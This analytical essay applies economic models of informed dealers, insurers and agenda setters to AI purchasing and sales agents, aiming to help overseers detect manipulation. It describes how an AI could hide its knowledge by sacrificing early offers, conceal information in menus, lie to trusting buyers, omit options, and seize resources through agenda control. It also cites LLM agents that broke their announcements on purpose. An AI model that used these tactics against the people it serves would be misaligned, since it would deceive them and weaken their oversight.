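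The false belief here is about the agent's aim, while in Calcagno and Lovo's model it is about the asset. The thresholds in the table therefore don't apply, but the comparison between an early loss and a later gain still does.

The size of later decisions also matters. Every round in the model is the same size, but suppose the last of two rounds is for ten units and the rivals put the chance of the high value at 0.9, correctly leaning towards it. A dealer with good news who used it at once would earn 0.1 in the first round and nothing in the second. If the dealer instead gave up the first round and revealed nothing, it would earn 1 in the second. An adviser's knowledge is likely to show most clearly in the final or biggest decision, and someone who reviewed only its small early offers could easily conclude that it knew nothing.

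This applies only if the system's objective extends beyond the current offer. A dealer never misleads in its last round, and a system that training and instructions reward only for the current order treats every round as the last. It may still steer that order, but it has no reason to accept a worse result on it for the sake of later ones. It is therefore worth finding out whether an agent's objective adds up results over a whole year before examining the lists of options it offers.

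Some evidence shows how language models behave over repeated rounds, though it comes from other games. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude-Opus-4.6. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in a restaurant game where splitting the bill rewards expensive orders, and 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Where the rates were highest, agents had already described the break in their private plans in more than 90% of cases.

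Several of the models broke their word most in the early rounds. Claude-Opus-4.6's rate fell from 100% in the opening round of the restaurant game to 6% in the next, then stayed between 12% and 28%. Only GPT-5.2, in a game where one player has to accept a loss for the group, became clearly less truthful over time, going from 10% to between 33% and 38%. The early peaks only weakly resemble Proposition 3, because the agents had no private facts about payoffs to protect and lost nothing by making a false announcement, whereas a misleading quote risks a real loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents may have become more honest after seeing that deception led to poor payoffs. The experiment does show that models can write down a plan to announce one thing and do another, and then follow it. An adviser would need to be able to do this to sacrifice early offers deliberately.

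### Changing the assumptions

In Calcagno and Lovo's model, the rival dealers know who has the private information. Calcagno and Lovo defend this assumption with interviews in which London dealers described some of their competitors as better informed than others. A manager may not know that the purchasing agent has read ten thousand payment records. But an informed dealer would do more harm to the others if they didn't suspect it. If the rivals thought that nobody had private information, they would all bid and ask 0.6 when p was 0.6. A dealer with good news could then bid slightly more in each of two rounds and earn 0.8 instead of 0.4, as long as nobody wondered why it kept buying. Dealers use misleading quotes because others suspect them of having information, so a system that people believe to be uninformed doesn't need them.

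The fixed end date seems to matter less than the freedom to profit from both buying and selling. *Private Information in Sequential Common-Value Auctions* (Hörner and Jamison, 2006) studies two bidders who compete for a series of identical objects with no final round. Only one of them knows what the objects are worth, and both can only buy. The informed bidder's knowledge always comes out in finite time, though it takes longer when the bidders are more patient, and the informed bidder ends up earning less than the uninformed one. The same holds for a long series of auctions with a known end.

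A buyer with bad news has nothing to gain from a lie, because it doesn't want the objects and can't sell them to anyone who has been misled. A buyer with good news can hide it only by bidding low, which lets the other bidder win objects cheaply, and eventually it has to bid more and reveal what it knows. In Calcagno and Lovo's market, by contrast, a dealer can sell a worthless asset to people it has persuaded that the asset is valuable. Hörner and Jamison's result depends on extra restrictions, including that the uninformed bidder looks only at the current auction, and they show that it fails without them. Still, it suggests that an adviser who can gain from only one kind of mistake may find a secret harder to keep, and less profitable, than would a dealer who can both buy and sell.

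The dealer doesn't need perfect knowledge either, at least in a single round. In *Market Microstructure*, Lovo (2025) restates that round for a dealer who knows only which of two average values applies, with some uncertainty remaining, and who faces some equally informed customers. The equilibrium is still unique and random, and it still reveals the dealer's information. The informed customers make everyone quote more cautiously. On a scale from 0 to 1, if one customer in five is informed and p is 0.5, the rival's bids run from 0 to 0.4 and its asks from 0.6 to 1. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer would quote the same 0.4 and 0.6 as its bid and ask. For the repeated game, Calcagno and Lovo only guess that informed customers would weaken the incentive to mislead without removing it.

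A bigger difference between the model and an adviser is that in the model the asset's value stays hidden until the end, while the manager finds out within weeks whether the bearings arrived. Such results would quickly correct a false belief about one supplier. To mislead the manager for longer, a system would have to do so about facts that take a long time to surface, or about its own aims, since a run of good results would only strengthen a false belief about those.

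The model also requires rival dealers. The dealer misleads them, but its profit comes from customers, who together lose 0.5 in a single round when p is 0.5. A manager who accepts whatever is at the top of the list is like a customer, and an adviser doesn't need to mislead someone who will take any offer. If the manager instead uses the last list to decide how carefully to check the next one, they are more like a rival dealer, and the adviser can gain by shaping their beliefs.

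Theorem 2 holds in every equilibrium of the model, but the thresholds in the table apply to one particular equilibrium. Calcagno and Lovo chose it because it fits what researchers have seen in real markets, and they leave open whether there are others. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper describes a set of equilibria in which the informed dealer's prices don't reveal what it knows.

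Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2018), in *Belief-free price formation*, look for pricing rules that are worth following whatever each dealer knows. Their dealers trade indefinitely with customers who are themselves informed. At first the dealers set prices that test what customers will pay. Once the orders indicate a value, the dealers quote on either side of it and profit from matching buyers with sellers. If later orders don't fit that value, they start testing again. A dealer who breaks the rule to exploit private information loses more later than it gains, because the others punish it. If the dealers are patient enough, they all price on public information alone, so their quotes never reveal what they privately know. An overseer therefore couldn't learn what such a dealer knew by waiting for its last or largest decision. Hörner and colleagues think this behavior is most plausible where a few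 firms handle most of the trade, as in corporate bonds.

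## Menus of contracts that hide what their designer knows

The dealers in the last two sections offered everyone the same pair of prices. Many sellers instead offer a menu and let customers sort themselves. An insurer might sell full coverage at a high price and partial coverage at a low one, expecting people who know they are at high risk to choose full coverage. Customers' choices then reveal what they know about their risk. If the insurer used private information to design the menu, customers may also be able to infer that information from the options offered.

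Economists call this the informed principal problem. The principal designs the terms, and the other party, here the customer, accepts or refuses them.

### An offer that is also a clue

*Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) gives the example of a seller who knows her product's quality and offers a warranty. A buyer may pay more both because the warranty covers repairs and because it suggests that the product is good. The seller therefore can't design the best contract by taking buyers' beliefs as given, since the contract changes those beliefs.

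*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes the dilemma this creates. To hide its information, the principal has to choose the same terms whatever it knows, but what it knows may affect which terms it prefers. Myerson's inscrutability principle addresses this by putting the principal's own choice inside the contract. For example, the seller could offer a contract that lets her decide, after the buyer signs, whether to supply the product with a warranty at one price or without it at a lower price. Sellers of good and poor products can both offer this contract, so the buyer can't infer the product's quality from the offer. An AI system could similarly present the same opening menu whatever it knew, then use its information in later decisions.

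Sometimes the secret is only about the principal's own goals, such as how badly a seller needs to sell. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, showed that the principal then almost always does better than if the customer knew the secret. The terms only have to be acceptable to the customer on average, so the principal can make them harsher in some cases and more generous in others.

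A secret about the product also changes what the customer gets. In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, Maskin and Tirole (1992) start from the best terms that the principal could get a customer to accept whatever the customer believed. Any feasible outcome that is at least as good for the principal as these terms, whatever the principal knows, can be an equilibrium. There are usually many such outcomes, and only some of them reveal the secret.

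Mylovanov and Tröger propose a way to choose among possible menus and apply it to a worker who knows her own productivity and proposes a contract to an employer. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. A worker can offer to do an extra task that is worthless to the employer and costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive one 1. A productive worker who does the task for a wage of 2 is left with 1.5. An unproductive worker who made the same offer would be left with 1, which she could earn anyway by admitting she is unproductive, so the employer can believe the offer. If 40% of workers are productive, the average worker is worth only 1.4, and a productive worker prefers to do the task. But if 60% are productive, the average is 1.6, and she does better by asking for that wage without revealing her productivity, so even a designer with favorable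 information may prefer a menu that hides it.

### An insurer that knows how traits go together

Often each side knows something the other doesn't. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an insurer that has learned from large amounts of data how people's traits are related. The customer knows one of their own traits, such as whether their habits are disciplined or indulgent. Neither side observes a second trait, a physical vulnerability to illness. The insurer knows the correlation between the two, ρ, which measures how strongly indulgent habits and vulnerability go together. The customer knows how common each trait is and how likely each value of ρ is, but not its actual value.

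Suppose half of all customers are disciplined and half are vulnerable, and expected yearly losses are as follows. These figures are invented to fit the model.

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Indulgent | $1,100 | $1,600 |

If ρ is 1, all indulgent customers and no disciplined ones are vulnerable, so the expected loss is $1,600 for an indulgent customer and $1,000 for a disciplined one. If ρ is −1, all disciplined customers and no indulgent ones are vulnerable, so the expected loss is $1,500 for a disciplined customer and $1,100 for an indulgent one. If ρ is −0.2, 60% of disciplined customers and 40% of indulgent ones are vulnerable, and the expected loss is $1,300 in both groups. Customers know their own habits but can't tell whether those habits make them a good or a bad risk.

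A supplier's AI sales agent offering repair plans to the factory manager could be in the same position. The manager knows how hard the factory runs its pumps, and the agent has data from thousands of other factories showing whether pumps that are run hard are more likely to have a hidden fault.

### What the customer's knowledge costs the insurer

Suppose first that everyone knows ρ. A policy has a price and a coverage level, x, the share of the loss that the insurer pays. Customers dislike risk, so they value full coverage at η/2 more than their expected loss, where η combines their dislike of risk with the variance of the loss. In this example η is 1, measured in thousands of dollars, so full coverage is worth an extra $500.

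When ρ is −0.2, the insurer charges everyone $1,800 for full coverage and makes $500 per customer. Customers gain nothing from knowing their own habits because both groups face the same risk.

When ρ is 0.6, disciplined customers expect to lose $1,100 and indulgent ones $1,500. If the insurer sold full coverage to disciplined customers for the $1,600 it is worth to them, indulgent customers would buy it too, and the insurer would make an average of $300 per customer. It makes more by selling disciplined customers 60% coverage for $1,080 and indulgent ones full coverage for $1,760. Indulgent customers would have paid up to $2,000 for full coverage, but they can gain $240 by taking the cheaper policy, so the insurer has to charge them $240 less. It makes $420 on each disciplined customer and $260 on each indulgent one, an average of $340.

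When indulgent customers are the higher risk, the general formulas are:

Profit = η/2 − (1 − q₁)Δ + (1 − q₁)²Δ² / (2ηq₁)

Low-risk coverage = 1 − (1 − q₁)Δ / (ηq₁)

Here q₁ is the share of disciplined customers and Δ is the difference between the two groups' expected losses. With η = 1, q₁ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, profit is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.34 and low-risk coverage is 0.6. The insurer could earn 0.5 if customers had no useful information. Selling everyone full coverage at a price that low-risk customers would accept would reduce this by 0.2, and cutting low-risk customers' coverage recovers 0.04.

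Profit is therefore highest when the customer's own knowledge makes no difference, and it falls on either side of that point, steeply at first and then more slowly.

### When to hide the correlation

Now suppose only the insurer knows the correlation ρ. It can tailor the menu to ρ, which separates customers more profitably but lets them work out ρ from the menu. Or it can offer the same menu for many values of ρ, which hides ρ but gives up the extra profit from tailoring.

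Brunnermeier and colleagues let the insurer commit in advance to a rule for which menu it offers at each value of ρ. Customers know the rule and use it to interpret the menu. Proposition 2 gives the most profitable rule. Let ρ\* be the correlation at which the customer's knowledge is worthless.

- If the average correlation equals ρ\*, the insurer reveals nothing.
- If the average is above ρ\*, the insurer pools every correlation below a cutoff and discloses every one above it. It sets the cutoff so that the pooled correlations average exactly ρ\*.
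- If the average is below ρ\*, the rule is the mirror image, with pooling above the cutoff and disclosure below it.

In the example, ρ\* is −0.2. If every correlation ρ from −1 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0, which is above ρ\*. The cutoff is 0.6, because the correlations between −1 and 0.6 average −0.2. When ρ is below 0.6, which happens four times out of five, customers see a single policy, full coverage for $1,800. They correctly infer that ρ averages −0.2 when they see this offer, conclude that their habits don't matter, and pay. When ρ is above 0.6, they see a menu that reveals it.

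The insurer offers one menu for correlations on opposite sides of ρ\* because doing so cancels out the customer's advantage. If ρ were equally likely to be −1 or 0.6, the insurer would make $340 in either case by disclosing it and $500 by hiding it. When both correlations are on the same side of ρ\*, a single menu doesn't cancel the advantage, and the insurer makes slightly more by offering a separate menu for each. With correlations of 0.6 and 1, it would make an average of $315 by disclosing ρ ($340 at 0.6 and $290 at 1) and $312.50 with a single menu.

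Averaged over all correlations ρ, the best rule earns the insurer $463 per customer. The insurer would earn $393 if it always disclosed ρ and about $453 if it offered the same menu regardless of ρ, so most of the gain over full disclosure comes from not revealing ρ.

The single policy is fair on average but not in each case. If ρ is actually 0.5, disciplined customers pay $175 more than the policy is worth to them and indulgent ones pay $175 less. Cave and Gelsomini's silent dealer moved money between buyers and sellers in a similar way.

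An AI system that offers a short, uniform menu may therefore still know something useful about the person choosing, and may have simplified the menu because of what it knows. The manager should be especially careful with an offer that makes the factory's own circumstances seem irrelevant, because the insurer in the model gains most from that belief.

### Keeping to the rule

All this depends on the insurer following its rule after it learns ρ, even when it could earn more by breaking it. When ρ is 1, the rule requires the insurer to disclose ρ, and it makes $290 per customer. If customers trusted the rule, the insurer could make $500 per customer by offering the $1,800 policy instead. But if customers expected the insurer to offer that policy regardless of ρ, they would take ρ to be 0 on average. Disciplined customers would then value full coverage at $1,750 and refuse to pay $1,800.

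An earlier draft, *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2023), defends the assumption of commitment by arguing that regulation and reputation may stop an insurer from adjusting each offer to what it has just learned. It also finds that without commitment, the insurer uses only a limited number of menus, usually one or two in the calculations, and in many cases makes no use of its information. In the 2026 version, Brunnermeier and colleagues report from ongoing work that lack of commitment greatly reduces the insurer's gain, but only if customers draw perfect inferences.

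Customers may not want the insurer to be able to commit to a rule. In the example, they keep an average of $25 each under the insurer's best rule, but they would keep $45 if the insurer couldn't commit and offered a single menu suited to the average correlation. Even if outside checks make an AI company's disclosure rule credible, the company may have designed the rule to its own advantage, so an overseer needs to examine what information the rule hides as well as whether the system follows it.

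*Learning to Price with Persuasion* (2026) similarly assumes that digital platforms can predict a product's value to a buyer better than the buyer can. The seller publishes a menu of qualities and prices and commits to a rule for telling buyers part of what it knows about how well each option suits them. The paper calculates how much data a seller needs to find a menu and a rule that are close to the most profitable. So a seller could use this strategy without first knowing buyers' tastes exactly.

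### Customers who believe the insurer or ignore the menu

To read a menu correctly, customers have to know which menus the insurer would have offered in other circumstances and then revise their beliefs by the right amount. Both steps are difficult. Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider two kinds of customer who don't do this. Gullible customers believe whatever correlation the insurer reports, while naive customers learn nothing from the menu or the insurer and assume the average correlation.

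Suppose ρ is 1 and the insurer tells gullible customers that it is −1. Disciplined customers then expect to lose $1,500 when the true figure is $1,000, and the insurer sells them 150% coverage, which pays out more than they lose, for $2,585. Indulgent customers expect to lose $1,100 when the true figure is $1,600, and they buy only 10% coverage, for $205. The insurer makes $565 per customer, compared with $290 if everyone knew ρ. The lower-risk customers buy far more insurance than the higher-risk ones. According to the 2023 draft, capping coverage at 100% wouldn't change the overall pattern.

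*Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) contains the proofs, in which the insurer always reports either the highest or the lowest possible correlation. In this example, those extremes aren't always the most profitable lies. When ρ is 0.6, reporting −1 earns $500, but reporting −0.2 earns $520. The proof doesn't account for pairs of policies that attract both groups only if customers hold a belief in the middle of the range. The insurer still gains by overinsuring low-risk customers, but the lie may be more moderate, and so harder to notice, than the one in the appendix.

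The insurer can't choose which mistake naive customers make. In the example, they always believe that ρ is 0. If ρ is really −1, indulgent customers overestimate their risk, and the insurer profits by selling them 125% coverage. But if ρ is −0.2, the insurer makes $456, less than the $500 it would make if customers knew the truth.

| Customer | Insurer's average profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Knows ρ | $393 |
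| Rational, and the insurer can commit | $463 |
| Naive | $460 |
| Gullible, and the insurer picks the most profitable lie | $516 |

The gullible customers pay so much that on average they would be better off uninsured, since full coverage creates only $500 of value to share. The insurer earns slightly less from naive customers than an insurer that can commit earns from rational ones. In this example, failing to read the menu does customers far less extra harm than believing what the insurer tells them.

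People who choose from an AI's menu can easily become gullible customers, because the system that chose the options often also explains them. If a manager asks the sales agent whether hard-run pumps are more likely to fail, then picks a repair plan based on the answer, the agent has set both the menu and the manager's belief. Asking another source would remove much of the danger, even if the manager still couldn't tell what the menu implied. A manager who ignored the explanation and relied on general experience would be closer to the naive customer, who is sometimes wrong but not in a direction the agent chose. An overseer with records of offers and outcomes could also check whether the most generous coverage goes to the people least likely to claim.

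### A rival or a disclosure rule

Brunnermeier and colleagues compare two ways to protect rational customers. One is to add a rival insurer that doesn't know ρ and offers a menu suited to the average correlation. The other is to force the informed insurer to publish ρ. Both help customers and reduce the informed insurer's profit, but competition raises the total gain from insurance while forced disclosure lowers it. The table applies their formulas to the example, rounded to the nearest dollar.

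| | Insurer's profit | Customer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed insurer alone, free to choose what to reveal | $463 | $25 | $487 |
| With an uninformed rival | $452 | $47 | $498 |
| With forced disclosure | $393 | $83 | $477 |

The rival's menu would leave indulgent customers $90 better off than they would be without insurance, and the informed insurer has to match that. It responds by hiding more of what it knows, pooling correlations up to 0.96 instead of 0.6, and by lowering the price of the single policy from $1,800 to $1,755. Everyone who buys that policy gets full coverage, so less of the value of insurance is lost.

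Forced disclosure instead reduces coverage. Once customers know ρ, the insurer can no longer sell them all the same full policy at the old price, so it tailors the menu every time and cuts the low-risk group's coverage. Customers as a whole gain because the insurer has to leave more money with the high-risk group, and low-risk customers no longer overpay for the pooled policy. According to the 2023 draft's abstract, competition also lowers total surplus, but in the draft's formal result total surplus stays the same or rises, as in the 2026 version.

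The result for competition depends on the rival's offer not being too generous, a condition the example easily meets. The appendix also fixes the value of that offer at $90, regardless of what customers learn about their risk. But an indulgent customer who discovered that ρ was 1 would gain $340 from the rival's full policy and only $240 from the informed insurer's. So the rival probably protects customers better than the table suggests.

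A second set of options can help someone choosing from an AI's menu, even if a less capable system produced it, because the informed AI then has to offer something at least as good. But more competition may also make the informed AI's menus less informative, so an overseer shouldn't treat a loss of information as proof that people are worse off.

In this example, publishing what the system knows gives rational customers $83 rather than $47, but it does nothing for people who stick to their old beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that teaching consumers how companies use their data may limit exploitation better than making the data public. Disclosure can also narrow the choices of some people it is meant to protect. If the sales agent had to publish what it knew about pump failures, it might offer low-risk factories only partial repair plans, even though they would willingly pay the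 full cost of complete coverage.

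## Proposals whose alternative only the proposer knows

The insurer's customers could choose between policies, but a person asked to approve an AI agent's plan often sees only one proposal and can say yes or no, sometimes without knowing what will happen if they refuse.

### When everyone knows what refusal leads to

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending, such as school budgets. An official or agency, known as the setter, knows what voters want and proposes a single budget, trying to get as much money as possible. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

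The same reasoning works for one chooser. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes how many crates of bearings to order, and its instructions reward large orders. The manager wants 50 crates and minds a crate too many as much as a crate too few. If the manager refuses, a standing order delivers 30. That is 20 too few, so the manager will accept anything up to 70, which is 20 too many, and the agent proposes 70. (As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, an indifferent chooser says yes.) If the standing order delivers 45, the manager will accept only proposals up to 55. For any standing order below 50, the largest proposal the manager will accept is 100 minus the standing order. If the standing order is 50 or more, the manager refuses any increase over it.

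An order of 70 leaves the manager no better off than a refusal would. The manager would much prefer 50 but can't get it by refusing 70, because only the proposer can offer it.

The setter gets more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal prove this for any number of voters and give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. They also criticized a 1976 bill in the US Congress that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency can ask for more money if it can threaten legislators with a budget of zero.

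People can therefore have less control when they must approve everything than when they must approve only what exceeds a set limit. If the manager has to approve every crate and refusing means getting no bearings at all, the manager will approve an order of 100. If the agent may order 45 crates without asking, the most it can get is 55 in total.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter can't change the fallback. An agent that manages the factory's stock might be able to change it, for example by letting the standing order lapse before asking for approval. Romer and Rosenthal also see some benefit in agenda control, because it always produces a decision, while open competition between proposals can cycle without settling on one.

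### When only the proposer knows

Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extended the model to a setter who alone knows what happens if voters reject the proposal. Voters then have to treat the proposal as evidence about that outcome.

Suppose the standing order will deliver either 30 or 45 crates, with equal probability, and only the agent has checked which. (The figures here and below are invented.) If the order will deliver 45 and the manager knows this, the agent can get at most 55. If the manager thinks the order will deliver 30, the agent can get 70. So when the order will deliver 45, the agent would like the manager to think it will deliver 30, and can try to create that impression by asking for 70.

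A manager who expects this learns nothing from a request for 70. Refusing would leave the manager 20 or 5 crates short, an average of 12.5, while accepting would mean 20 too many, so the manager refuses. If a request doesn't reveal the fallback, the manager will accept at most 62.5. In one equilibrium the agent proposes 62.5 in both cases, which is called pooling.

| | Refusal leads to 30 | Refusal leads to 45 |
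|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the fallback | 70 | 55 |
| Manager draws inferences from the proposal | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Manager always believes that the fallback is 30 | 70 | 70 |

The careful manager ends up 12.5 crates from the ideal on average, whether or not the fallback is secret, while the trusting manager is always 20 crates away.

In this example, no equilibrium fully reveals the agent's fallback, even if the manager sometimes refuses large requests. Suppose a request for 55 crates always passes and a request for 70 passes 40% of the time. An agent with a fallback of 45 would then average 55 crates with either request, so it would have no reason to lie. But an agent with a fallback of 30 would average only 46 by truthfully asking for 70, so it would ask for 55 as well. Refusal hurts the agent more when its fallback is worse, so a refusal rate high enough to deter the bluff also deters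 the honest request.

The agent also gains if the manager becomes more pessimistic in general about what happens after a refusal. If the manager thought there was a 90% chance that the fallback was 30, a proposal of 68.5 would pass in both cases.

### When the proposer is unsure what will pass

The result changes when the proposer doesn't know exactly what the chooser wants. In *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, Banks (1993) assumed that only the proposer knows the fallback and that voters' preferences are private. Proposals then reveal the fallback to voters. They are also lower than they would be if voters already knew the fallback, and they pass more often. Banks proved that an equilibrium with these properties exists and that it is the only one to meet a common test of whether voters' beliefs are reasonable.

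To see why, suppose the agent knows only that the manager's ideal order is between 40 and 60 crates, with every value equally likely. The manager accepts any proposal closer to the ideal than the fallback is. The table shows the agent's best proposals and how often the manager accepts them.

| Refusal leads to | Manager knows the fallback | Only the agent knows the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Proposes 60, passes 75% of the time | Proposes about 50.7, passes 98% of the time |
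| 45 | Proposes 60, passes 37.5% of the time | Proposes 60, passes 37.5% of the time |

When the fallback is secret, an agent whose fallback is worth 30 crates asks for less to show that its fallback is bad. An agent whose fallback is worth 45 has no reason to copy it. If it asks for 60, it gains 15 crates over its fallback 37.5% of the time, or 5.6 on average. If it asked for 50.7, it would gain 5.7 crates nearly every time, which averages about the same. The agent with the fallback of 30 has much more to lose from a refusal, so it will give up more crates to make acceptance nearly certain.

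A modest request is therefore a sign that refusal would go badly, whereas in Romer and Rosenthal's model a bad fallback leads to a large request. Not knowing the fallback even helps the manager here. When the fallback is 30, the manager ends up about 5 crates from the ideal on average, compared with 8.75 if the manager had known it. The agent's average order falls from 52.5 to about 50.4, so the agent would be better off if it could prove what refusal leads to.

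The manager can draw this inference only by knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent trained to win approval might make modest requests whatever the fallback was. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, criticizes Banks's earlier model for requiring voters to know exactly which trade-offs the setter would accept in every situation.

Lupia studies the opposite problem, in which voters know the fallback but can't tell what the proposal would do. A manager who approves a 60-page supply contract without reading it is in this position. The contract's details can't affect the manager's decision, so the agent has no reason to compromise on them. Lupia shows that, under some conditions, voters then face a choice between the fallback and the setter's own favorite policy, and may choose differently than they would with full information.

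A reliable endorsement can help these voters, even if it reveals only whether the proposal would move policy left or right. The cost of making a proposal is another simple clue. If a ballot campaign is expensive, voters know that the setter expects a large enough gain to justify the expense, so the proposal is unlikely to be a small change. This clue is weaker for AI systems because they can draft proposals for almost nothing.

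### Proposers who can ask again

A refusal may also lead to another proposal. In Rosenthal and Zame's *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (2022), the setter makes a second proposal if voters reject the first, and voters consider this when they vote on the first. A manager who doesn't know what the agent will propose next doesn't know the real alternative to the current offer, even after seeing the standing order.

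*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals to several voters, each against whatever policy won the previous vote. With enough rounds, the setter gets its favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, even though voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to later proposals. This result mainly requires that for any policy except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. That condition often holds when people are dividing something up.

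Suppose three departments share 100 hours of an engineer's time, and an AI scheduler wants those hours for its own project. Each proposal below gives two departments slightly more time than they had before.

| | Department A | Department B | Department C | AI's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| After vote 1 | 41 | 0 | 21 | 38 |
| After vote 2 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 77 |
| After vote 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 97 |

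These departments are shortsighted, and two of them could have stopped the process at the start by voting no. Ali and colleagues' result is stronger because their voters can see where each vote will lead. The setter still wins by finding a new majority that prefers the setter's next proposal to the eventual result of refusing it. The scheduler needs no private information to do this, only the sole right to make proposals. A single manager with a fixed ideal is safer, because once the order is 50 crates, no change is better for both the manager and the agent.

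### Options and facts left out

An agent can also make refusal look worse by withholding information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument, now known as unraveling, that a seller often can't hide bad news by staying silent, because a skeptical buyer assumes the worst.

Suppose the agent wants the manager to accept Calder and has Calder's audit report, which gives a score from 1 to 5. All scores are equally likely, and the agent can show the report or withhold it but can't fake it. If the manager assumed a missing report meant an average score of 3, the agent would show every 4 and 5. A missing report would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the agent would do better to show a 3 too. That would leave only 1s and 2s hidden, with an average of 1.5, so the agent would also show the 2s. Only a 1 would be left to hide, so the manager would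 treat a missing report as a 1.

The same reasoning applies to the fallback. Suppose the manager's ideal is known to be 50 crates. If the agent can show the manager the standing order, it will do so when the order is for 30. If the agent doesn't show it, the manager can infer that the order is for 45. The agent gets 70 in the first case and 55 in the second, as it would if the manager already knew the fallback. A careful manager gains nothing on average compared with pooling at 62.5, but asking for the document protects a manager who would otherwise have believed whatever the agent said.

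Unraveling depends on the manager knowing that the information exists and that the agent has it. Suppose the agent has an audit report only half the time, and the manager knows this. The agent can then hide scores of 1 and 2, because the manager can't tell whether the agent is hiding a report or doesn't have one. The manager's best estimate after seeing no report is about 2.6. A manager who has never heard of audit reports will keep assuming an average score of 3, even though the hidden scores average 1.5.

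An omitted option is often of this last type. Suppose a fourth supplier, Denholm, would sell the factory exactly 50 crates. A manager who knew this would refuse any larger order and call Denholm, but one who has never heard of Denholm thinks that refusing means getting 30 crates, and so accepts 70. By leaving Denholm out, the agent can get the same result as if it had made the fallback worse, even if everything it tells the manager is true. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because evidence can only change the odds of possibilities the manager has already thought of.

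The manager may still suspect that something is missing, and that may be a good reason to ask someone else. But a general suspicion doesn't lead the manager to Denholm, and it applies equally to an agent that searched thoroughly and hid nothing. Suspicion is more useful if the agent has to keep a record of every supplier it found, because the manager then knows what to ask for and can treat a missing record as a bad sign.

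### RAND's model of agenda control

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), at the research organization RAND, include this kind of influence in a broader account of how people could lose control of collective decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

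RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) presents a model with three ways for AI to reduce human agency. Organizations can remove people from decisions, they can give AI systems their own decision-making power, or AI systems can gain agenda control by shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded.

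Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten, all entirely human. If AI systems replace two members, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human. If the two members leave without being replaced, the minimal size falls to two.

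The model's end point is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, which means that power is concentrated, whoever holds it. Five human directors who must all agree also form the only minimal coalition on their board, so the end point indicates lost human agency only when combined with a measure of who the members are.

Agenda control is harder to measure than committee membership. If all five members of a committee are human but an AI writes the shortlist, any three members can choose among the listed options. They can't choose an option the AI left out, so the AI belongs to every coalition that is decisive for that option. An evaluator who counted only votes would miss this, and would need to know which options the AI could have listed to measure it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people. They also recommend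 minimum levels of human participation in important decisions and checks on whether organizations could take decisions back from AI.

None of the three measures accounts for who knows what, so coalition counts can show that a person has the final say without showing how much that person can affect the outcome. The manager who approves the bearings order is a decisive, entirely human coalition of one, whether or not the manager knows what refusal leads to. But when refusal leads to 45 crates, an informed manager ends up with 55 and a trusting one with 70.

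In RAND's interview, Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. Banks's results make that rate hard to interpret. When the agent knew the manager's ideal, it could choose proposals that always passed, whether the manager was informed or trusting. When it didn't know the ideal and the fallback was 30, keeping the fallback secret cut refusals from 25% to 2% and brought the order closer to what the manager wanted. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. To interpret a low override rate, auditors would also need to find out what the system knew about the consequences of refusal and whether the people approving its proposals knew it too.

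## Telling exploitation from helpful selection and unintended bias

A purchasing agent that leaves a supplier off its list may be protecting the manager, serving somebody else or repeating a habit. The omission is strategic framing only if four conditions hold:

1. Knowledge: the AI knows something that the chooser doesn't about how the options will turn out, for the chooser or for the AI's own objective.
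2. A different aim: the AI's objective ranks the options differently from how the chooser would rank them with the same knowledge.
3. Control: the AI fixes at least some of the offered terms.
4. Incomplete inference: the chooser doesn't work out from the terms what the AI knew when it set them.

### Three agents with the same shortlist

Suppose three AI purchasing agents each list the suppliers Arden and Brook and leave out Calder. The careful agent has predicted from payment records that Calder will go out of business. The commission agent favors suppliers who pay a fee to the company that built it, and Calder pays none. The habitual agent picked up a tendency in training to list only long-established firms, and Calder opened three years ago. The commission and habitual agents can also read the payment records, but they don't use them.

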